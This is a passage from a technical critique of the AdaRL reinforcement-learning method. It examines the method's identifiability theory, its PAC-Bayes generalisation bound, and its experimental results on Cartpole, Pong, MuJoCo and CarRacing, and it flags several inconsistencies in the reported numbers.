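A rotation by 45 degrees gives the new components $u_1=(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $u_2=(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$. In these terms the same system becomes

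$$u_{1,t}=0.7\,u_{1,t-1}+0.2\,u_{2,t-1}+\eta'_{1,t},\qquad u_{2,t}=0.2\,u_{1,t-1}+0.7\,u_{2,t-1}+\eta'_{2,t},$$

$$r_{t+1}\approx0.71\,u_{1,t}+0.71\,u_{2,t}.$$

The rotation changes the reward weights from $(1,0)$ to about $(0.71,0.71)$. Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction looks the same after a rotation, so both descriptions fit the data equally well. The original has one necessary component and the rotated version has two.

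The choice between them depends on a sparsity penalty. In this example the penalty correctly favors the original, whose absolute coefficients add up to 2.4, compared with about 3.2 for the rotated version. The proof in the ICML paper includes a recommendation to use such penalties to choose among equivalent models, but does not show that the sparsest model is the true one. If both components had the coefficient 0.9 and the true reward weights were $(0.71,0.71)$, a rotation could leave the dynamics unchanged and concentrate the reward in one component. The penalty would then favor the wrong variables, although they would be more convenient for a policy in that single environment.

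A rotation does not remove information, so a policy that receives both $u_1$ and $u_2$ can still act optimally. But it can make transfer harder. If a change factor affects only $s_2$, the policy does not need that factor. After the rotation, the factor affects both $u_1$ and $u_2$, so AdaRL would keep it and use target data to estimate it.

### Later identifiability results

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, extend the theory to nonlinear environments. They divide the state's components into four blocks, according to whether the latest action directly affects a component and whether a chain of arrows leads from that component to the reward. They prove that the data determine each block up to an invertible transformation. The true components may still be mixed within a block, but those relevant to the reward are separate from the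 rest, which is what a policy needs. On synthetic data that met the assumptions, the true and recovered blocks predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of about 0.98, where 1 means perfect prediction.

The proof requires that the current image and the future reward together determine the state and any other influences on the reward. It also requires the derivatives of this relationship to vary enough, which rules out linear systems. The theorem does not cover AdaRL's Cartpole experiments with images, because a single frame shows neither the cart's velocity nor the pole's, and one number for future reward cannot supply both. Liu and colleagues leave environments that differ between domains to future work.

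Yang and colleagues prove stronger results for both the state and the change factors. Their Theorem 1 shows that each state component can be recovered separately, up to an invertible function of that component. If the Markov condition and faithfulness also hold, the masks can be recovered too. The theorem assumes that the learned components are independent of one another given the previous state, that the dynamics vary enough, and that the image and reward determine the state.

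Their Theorem 2 covers the values of $\theta$, which AdaRL's theorems do not. It allows nonlinear observations and rewards but requires linear dynamics with an additive change factor:

$$s_t=As_{t-1}+Ba_{t-1}+C\theta_k^s+\epsilon_t^s.$$

It also assumes that the initial state is known. A constant wind could fit this equation, but gravity in Cartpole doesn't, because gravity's effect on the pole is multiplied by the sine of its angle. For nonlinear dynamics, Yang and colleagues report only that the learned factors rose or fell consistently with the true ones.

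*World Action Verifier* (2026) restates a theorem by Lachapelle and colleagues that directly addresses the use of sparsity. The theorem applies to models with a sparse graph and an invertible observation function. If the true graph meets a certain condition, the data determine the components up to their order and an invertible function of each. Some condition on the graph is necessary because mixing two components does not always add arrows. In Cartpole, the angular velocity plus any multiple of the angle has the same incoming and outgoing arrows as the angular velocity alone, so counting arrows cannot distinguish the two.

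*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) shows that training on many tasks can identify the latent variables if the model favours simple functions. AdaRL also combines several training environments with a preference for simplicity, but it measures simplicity by the number and strength of arrows rather than by the generalised notion of a function's degree used in the paper's theorem.

Other work, such as LeJEPA, learns a representation by predicting later representations instead of reconstructing images. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves that LeJEPA recovers the state up to a linear transformation when the latent variables are Gaussian, but leaves open how to identify the effects of actions. The data also have to cover the state space well. For a simulated robot arm, the guarantee held when the sampling covered all directions evenly, but not when the data came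 from a policy pursuing a goal. AdaRL's random policy avoids that bias, though random pushes in Cartpole rarely keep the pole balanced for long.

*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) adds actions to the analysis, for linear dynamics. Their effects can be identified only if the actions still vary once the state is known, as random actions do. The state can be recovered only up to an orthogonal transformation, so the ambiguity in the 45-degree example remains. *DSReg* (2026) addresses this problem by trying to recover individual latent variables without reconstruction. It argues that a mixture of these variables may be inadequate for a controller that moves one object or a monitor that watches one factor.

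### What the generalisation bound says

AdaRL's Theorem 2 is about new domains rather than the graph. It limits the expected error of a value function that depends on $\theta_k^{min}$, using a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee that holds with high probability for a distribution over models. For $n$ source domains with $m$ samples each, the bound is

$$er\le\hat{er}+\sqrt{\frac{D+\log(2nm/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}+\sqrt{\frac{D+\log(2n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}.$$

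Here $\hat{er}$ is the average training error, $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails, and $D$ is the KL divergence between the chosen distribution over change factors and one fixed before seeing the data. The loss lies between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative.

With five domains, 10,000 samples from each, $\delta=0.05$ and the most favourable value, $D=0$, the sample term is about 0.03 and the domain term about 0.81. More data from the same five domains would hardly help. The domain term depends on the number of source domains, which differs between the experiments:

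| Experiment | Source domains | Domain term |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, rotation | 2 | 1.48 |
| Pong, colour | 3 | 1.09 |
| Pong, image size | 4 | 0.92 |
| Cartpole, gravity | 5 | 0.81 |
| Pong, reward | 7 | 0.69 |

For rotation and colour, the bound is uninformative even if the training error is zero. Reducing the domain term to 0.1 would take about 500 source domains.

The theorem also assumes that the source domains and the new domain are independent draws from one distribution. But the Cartpole experiments use hand-picked gravity settings, and the target value of 55 lies outside the source range. The training error compares the learned values with the optimal ones, which an agent normally doesn't know. The bound doesn't include the target sample size, so the theorem can't be used to work out how much data AdaRL needs to estimate $\theta$ in a new domain.

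## Does the method adapt from a few samples?

AdaRL's generalisation bound has no term for the amount of target data, so the evidence for quick adaptation comes from experiments. Huang and colleagues tested the method on changed versions of Cartpole and Pong. With a target sample size of 50, AdaRL had the highest average score in 23 of 24 settings, excluding the oracle. This is good evidence that a little target data can be enough. But Huang and colleagues never define a sample, and some scores change with the target sample size when they should not.

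### How the tests work

Most of the experiments change a single property of the game. One group changes gravity and the mass of the cart together.

| Game | Property | Source domains | Target inside the range | Target outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | gravity | 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Cartpole | mass of the cart | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |
| Cartpole | image noise | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
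| Pong | image noise | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 | 1.0 | 2.75 |
| Pong | rotation | 0°, 180° | 90° | 270° |
| Pong | colour | original, green, red | yellow | white |
| Pong | reduction in image size | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Pong | linear reward, $\alpha$ | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Pong | non-linear reward, $\alpha$ | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4 | 1 |

The last two columns are not very informative for rotation. Angles wrap around at 360 degrees, so 270 degrees is exactly as far from the two source angles as 90 degrees is.

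The experiments compare AdaRL with CAVIA and PEARL when the agent sees the full state of Cartpole, and with PNN, PSM and Meta-Q-learning (MQL) when it plays from images. PNN keeps the networks trained on the source domains and learns new connections from them, PSM groups states that require the same behaviour, and MQL is a meta-learning method. Other comparisons are a version of AdaRL without masks, in which every variable may influence every other, and a pooled policy that ignores the differences between domains. The oracle trains entirely in the target domain.

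In Cartpole and Pong, every method learns its policy with the same algorithm and hyperparameters. This removes one source of unfairness, but settings that suit AdaRL may not suit a method such as PEARL, whose designers tested it on continuous control.

Each score is an average over 30 runs. According to the appendix, the runs differ in the random seed used for policy learning. If so, the reported spread leaves out variation in which target data the agent collected, which could matter a good deal with only 20 or 50 samples.

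### What is one sample?

Each target sample seems to be a rollout, or sequence of steps, rather than a single step. The algorithm records "a few rollouts" in the target domain. The largest target sample size in most of the tests is 10,000, which is also the number of 40-step trials that Huang and colleagues collected in each Cartpole source domain. In the instructions for the released software, Adaptive-RL's *AdaRL code*, the command for the two gravity targets reads from a folder whose name contains "len40" and "trial10000".

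A sample in Cartpole is therefore probably a trial of up to 40 steps. If so, 20 samples contain up to 800 steps, 50 contain up to 2,000, and 10,000 contain up to 400,000. If a sample were a single step, 50 samples would cover little more than one full trial.

Either amount is small next to the source data. AdaRL fits its model to about 400,000 random steps from each source domain, or two million across the five gravity settings, and then takes more steps in those domains to learn its policy. On the likelier reading, 50 target samples equal 0.5 percent of the random data from one source domain. AdaRL can thus add a domain with a few samples, but only after extensive training on the source domains, so it is most useful to someone who expects many new domains.

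The Cartpole trials may also be unusually informative. The same folder name contains "thetathreshold45", which suggests that each trial continued until the pole had tilted by 45 degrees, whereas standard Cartpole stops at 12. If gravity's effect is proportional to the sine of the tilt, a step at 45 degrees provides almost 12 times as much information about gravity as one at 12 degrees.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether training on random play limits what the model learns. They fitted the model once to random play and once to play by trained policies, and found little difference. This is weak evidence because the check covers only one latent component of the gravity model, after 20 of the 1,000 training epochs.

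### Scores with 50 samples

These are average scores from images at a target sample size of 50. The highest possible score in standard Pong is 21.

| Target | Pooled policy | Best rival | AdaRL without masks | AdaRL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, gravity 55 | 69.7 | 330.6 (MQL) | 298.6 | 353.4 | 408.6 |
| Cartpole, mass 5.5 | 216.4 | 1032.7 (PSM) | 1219.5 | 1467.5 | 1498.6 |
| Cartpole, noise 2.75 | 1002.8 | 3298.5 (MQL) | 2018.9 | 3640.9 | 4465.2 |
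| Pong, rotated 90° | 6.18 | 15.79 (MQL) | 14.27 | 18.97 | 18.65 |
| Pong, rotated 270° | 6.40 | 10.82 (PSM, MQL) | 12.67 | 15.75 | 19.86 |
| Pong, white | 8.26 | 17.66 (PSM) | 17.92 | 19.03 | 19.78 |
| Pong, size factor 9 | 6.60 | 11.45 (MQL) | 12.80 | 17.82 | 19.01 |
| Pong, noise 2.75 | 6.02 | 15.77 (MQL) | 14.65 | 18.30 | 18.26 |

With the heavy cart, AdaRL reached 98 percent of the oracle's score, while the pooled policy reached 14 percent. A policy clearly performs better when it has information about which domain it is in. The masks add a smaller and less certain gain. AdaRL scored higher with them than without them in all 24 settings, but the difference was statistically significant in only 17.

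The heavy cart is not one of those 17. AdaRL's standard deviation there is 837 with masks and 1,014 without. If the runs are independent, the 248-point difference in mean score has a standard error of about 240, so it could easily be due to chance. In Pong at 270 degrees, the masks add 3.08 points with a standard error of about 0.8, which is much stronger evidence that they help.

AdaRL's score with the heavy cart falls from 1467.5 to 1001.7 when it receives the full state instead of images, which is hard to explain because it then has less to infer. Its full-state score is only 29 points above CAVIA's, with standard deviations of 273 and 401, yet Huang and colleagues report the lead as significant. Their test ranks the differences between paired runs, so its result can differ from a comparison of averages, but a lead this small matters little in practice.

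The result for Pong at 90 degrees is more surprising. In both source domains the paddles move up and down the screen, but in the target they move from side to side. The network that processes the images keeps its weights from the source domains, which contained no such images. It is hard to see how adjusting two numbers could make the network work on them, let alone make AdaRL match an agent trained on the rotated game. This result needs independent replication more than any of the others.

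Of the 14 image-based settings that leave the reward unchanged, eight test changes in noise, colour or image size. These eight change only the image, and according to AdaRL's theory the best policy stays the same. A high score on them means the estimated $\theta$ helped the agent interpret the image, but it is little evidence that the method can adapt the policy itself.

### Does the advantage grow as data shrink?

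Huang and colleagues write that AdaRL's gains are larger at smaller sample sizes. Their appendix gives the scores needed to check this.

| Target, from images | Method | 20 samples | 50 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, gravity 55 | AdaRL | 198.4 | 353.4 | 410.6 |
| | PSM | 156.8 | 273.8 | 457.3 |
| | pooled policy | 54.0 | 69.7 | 161.3 |
| Cartpole, mass 5.5 | AdaRL | 1082.5 | 1467.5 | 1486.3 |
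| | without masks | 764.2 | 1219.5 | 1297.4 |
| Pong, rotated 270° | AdaRL | 12.70 | 15.75 | 17.93 |
| | without masks | 11.92 | 12.67 | 17.25 |

The claim does not hold for the masks. In Pong at 270 degrees, they add 0.78 points with 20 samples, 3.08 with 50 and 0.68 with 10,000. In 11 of the 14 image-based settings without reward changes, they help most with 50 samples, the sample size used in the main text. They help more with 20 samples than with 10,000 in only seven of the 14.

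The evidence for the claim is somewhat stronger when AdaRL is compared with other methods. AdaRL's lead over the best rival is larger at 20 samples than at 10,000 in nine of those 14 settings. With 10,000 samples, a rival sometimes wins. PSM scores 457.3 to AdaRL's 410.6 at gravity 55, and PEARL scores 1294.5 to AdaRL's 1263.5 with the heavy cart when the full state is visible. Rivals should gain more from extra target data because AdaRL can use it only to refine $\theta$, while other methods can adjust more.

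AdaRL sometimes needs more than 20 samples to adapt well. At gravity 55, it reaches 49 percent of the oracle's score with 20 samples and 86 percent with 50.

The pooled policy's scores cast doubt on all of these comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the policy as a fixed model learned from the source domains, so the amount of target data should not affect it. Yet it scores higher with 10,000 target samples than with 20 in all 14 settings, and its score triples at gravity 55. With 30 runs at each sample size, random variation in policy learning cannot explain a difference that large.

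### What the change factors track

In Cartpole, the estimated $\theta$ is close to a linear function of gravity. It is a nonlinear but monotonic function of the cart's mass, as the effect of mass on the motion would suggest. AdaRL never receives the gravity or the mass, so it has recovered a physical quantity from how the pole and cart move, which is the clearest sign that $\theta$ plays its intended role in the theory.

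The estimates for gravity and mass also barely depend on the target sample size. That fits the claim that a few samples are enough, but it makes the scores harder to understand. AdaRL changes only $\theta$ in the target domain, so if $\theta$ is nearly the same at 20 and 50 samples, the agent should play almost equally well, unless its policy is extremely sensitive to small errors in $\theta$. But at gravity 55, its score nearly doubles from 20 to 50 samples.

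For rotation, Huang and colleagues report the two learned numbers at each angle. The first of them is:

| Target sample size | 0° (source) | 90° (target) | 180° (source) | 270° (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.69 | −1.23 | 0.79 | 1.38 |
| 50 | −2.01 | −0.87 | 1.85 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | −2.32 | −1.78 | 1.69 | 0.44 |

They describe each component as a monotonic function of the angle, meaning one that only rises or only falls, but at 50 and 10,000 samples this component rises up to 180 degrees and then falls. A full turn brings the picture back to where it started, so a smooth measure of rotation must also return to its starting value, and the fall is not a fault in the method.

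A bigger problem is that the values in the source columns vary between rows. AdaRL learns the values for 0 and 180 degrees and for the source colours before it uses any target data, so they should be identical in every row. Together with the pooled policy's changing scores, this suggests that Huang and colleagues refitted their models for each sample size, or that something else changed with the sample size. If so, comparing the scores at 20, 50 and 10,000 samples does not isolate the effect of target data. Comparisons between methods at one sample size are less affected.

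The tests also make AdaRL's task much easier. Huang and colleagues chose the size of $\theta$ to suit each kind of change, using one number for a linear reward and two for a non-linear one. Nearly every experiment varies one known property, so AdaRL seldom has to work out which of several properties has changed. The hardest case in this respect changes gravity and mass together. With the full state visible and 50 samples, AdaRL reaches 72 percent of the oracle's score in that case inside the training range and 73 percent outside it.

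### Changing rewards and simulated robots

When the reward changes, AdaRL adapts less well from 50 samples. In Pong with a linear reward and $\alpha=0.5$, it scores 5.81 with 50 samples, 7.69 with 10,000 and 7.93 with 50,000, against 7.98 for the oracle. At $\alpha=0.9$ with 50 samples, it scores 6.12, slightly below MQL's 6.21. Most of its leads over rival methods in these tests are not significant with 50 samples.

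Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so it is unclear how much adaptation these tests require. The scores are also puzzling. The non-linear reward is $\alpha L/(d+3L)$, where $d$ is again the distance of the hit from the paddle's centre and $L$ is half the paddle's length. If the score is the sum of these rewards, an equally good player should earn four times as much at $\alpha=4$ as at $\alpha=1$, but the oracle earns 7.62 at $\alpha=4$ and 41.36 at $\alpha=1$. Either the score includes something else or the labels of the two settings are swapped.

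Huang and colleagues also tested AdaRL on two robots, Cheetah and Ant, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each robot has to run at a set speed, which differs between tasks. AdaRL trained on 20 tasks per robot, then used 50,000 target samples.

| Robot | MAML | CAVIA | AdaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | −89.8 (±4.1) | −86.5 (±2.0) | −81.7 (±3.2) |
| Ant | 100.4 (±10.9) | 95.7 (±6.9) | 106.8 (±8.4) |

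AdaRL does best on both robots, but 50,000 samples is a lot, particularly when the tasks differ in a single number. The result shows that the method works on continuous control, but not whether it adapts quickly there.

AdaRL's designers ran the rival methods themselves in all of these experiments. Feng and colleagues extended AdaRL to handle change factors that vary over time, but Feng and Huang also worked on AdaRL, so the extension is not an independent check.

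### The companion paper's tests

The experiments in *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints* test whether a policy benefits from receiving only the ASR, not whether the policy transfers.

The main test is CarRacing, a driving game in which the agent steers, accelerates and brakes. Covering the whole track earns 1,000 points, and each frame loses the agent 0.1 points. In one version, the researchers replaced the background with unrelated video, which a policy should ignore. They compared AdaRL there with Dreamer, which learns a model from images and trains its policy on outcomes the model predicts, and DBC, which learns a representation without reconstructing images.

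| Method | Score after 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| Dreamer | 621 (±124.5) |
| DBC | 803 (±112.5) |
| ASR, trained on real experience | 938 (±87.2) |
| ASR, with imagined experience added | 954 (±98.6) |

The paper's table labels the figures in brackets as standard errors, but they cannot be. No race can earn more than 1,000 points, so an average of 938 can have a standard error of at most 62, however many runs there are. The figures are more likely standard deviations. If so, and if this test used five random seeds like the paper's other tests, the lead over Dreamer is clear. The lead over DBC is about twice its standard error, which is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The difference between the two ASR versions is not evidence that either is better.

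Without the video, ASRs also beat an earlier world-model method's best average score in CarRacing by 65 points. In VizDoom, where the agent dodges fireballs and earns a point for every step it survives, a policy using ASRs lasted about 400 steps longer than DRQN, a Q-learning network that has memory and works directly from images.

The comparison gives ASRs an advantage. The researchers limited the main rivals, including Dreamer and DBC, to 21 latent components, the number that their tuned threshold had kept from the ASR model's 32. Every policy therefore gets an input of the same size, but the ASR model can store the background video in its other 11 components, while Dreamer has to fit everything it reconstructs into 21.

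The same applies to the test meant to isolate the ASR terms in the objective. The researchers removed those terms and again allowed only 21 components. The agent did much worse, but some of that loss may come from the smaller model. Comparing the 21 selected components with all 32 from the same fitted model would show how much the selection contributes.
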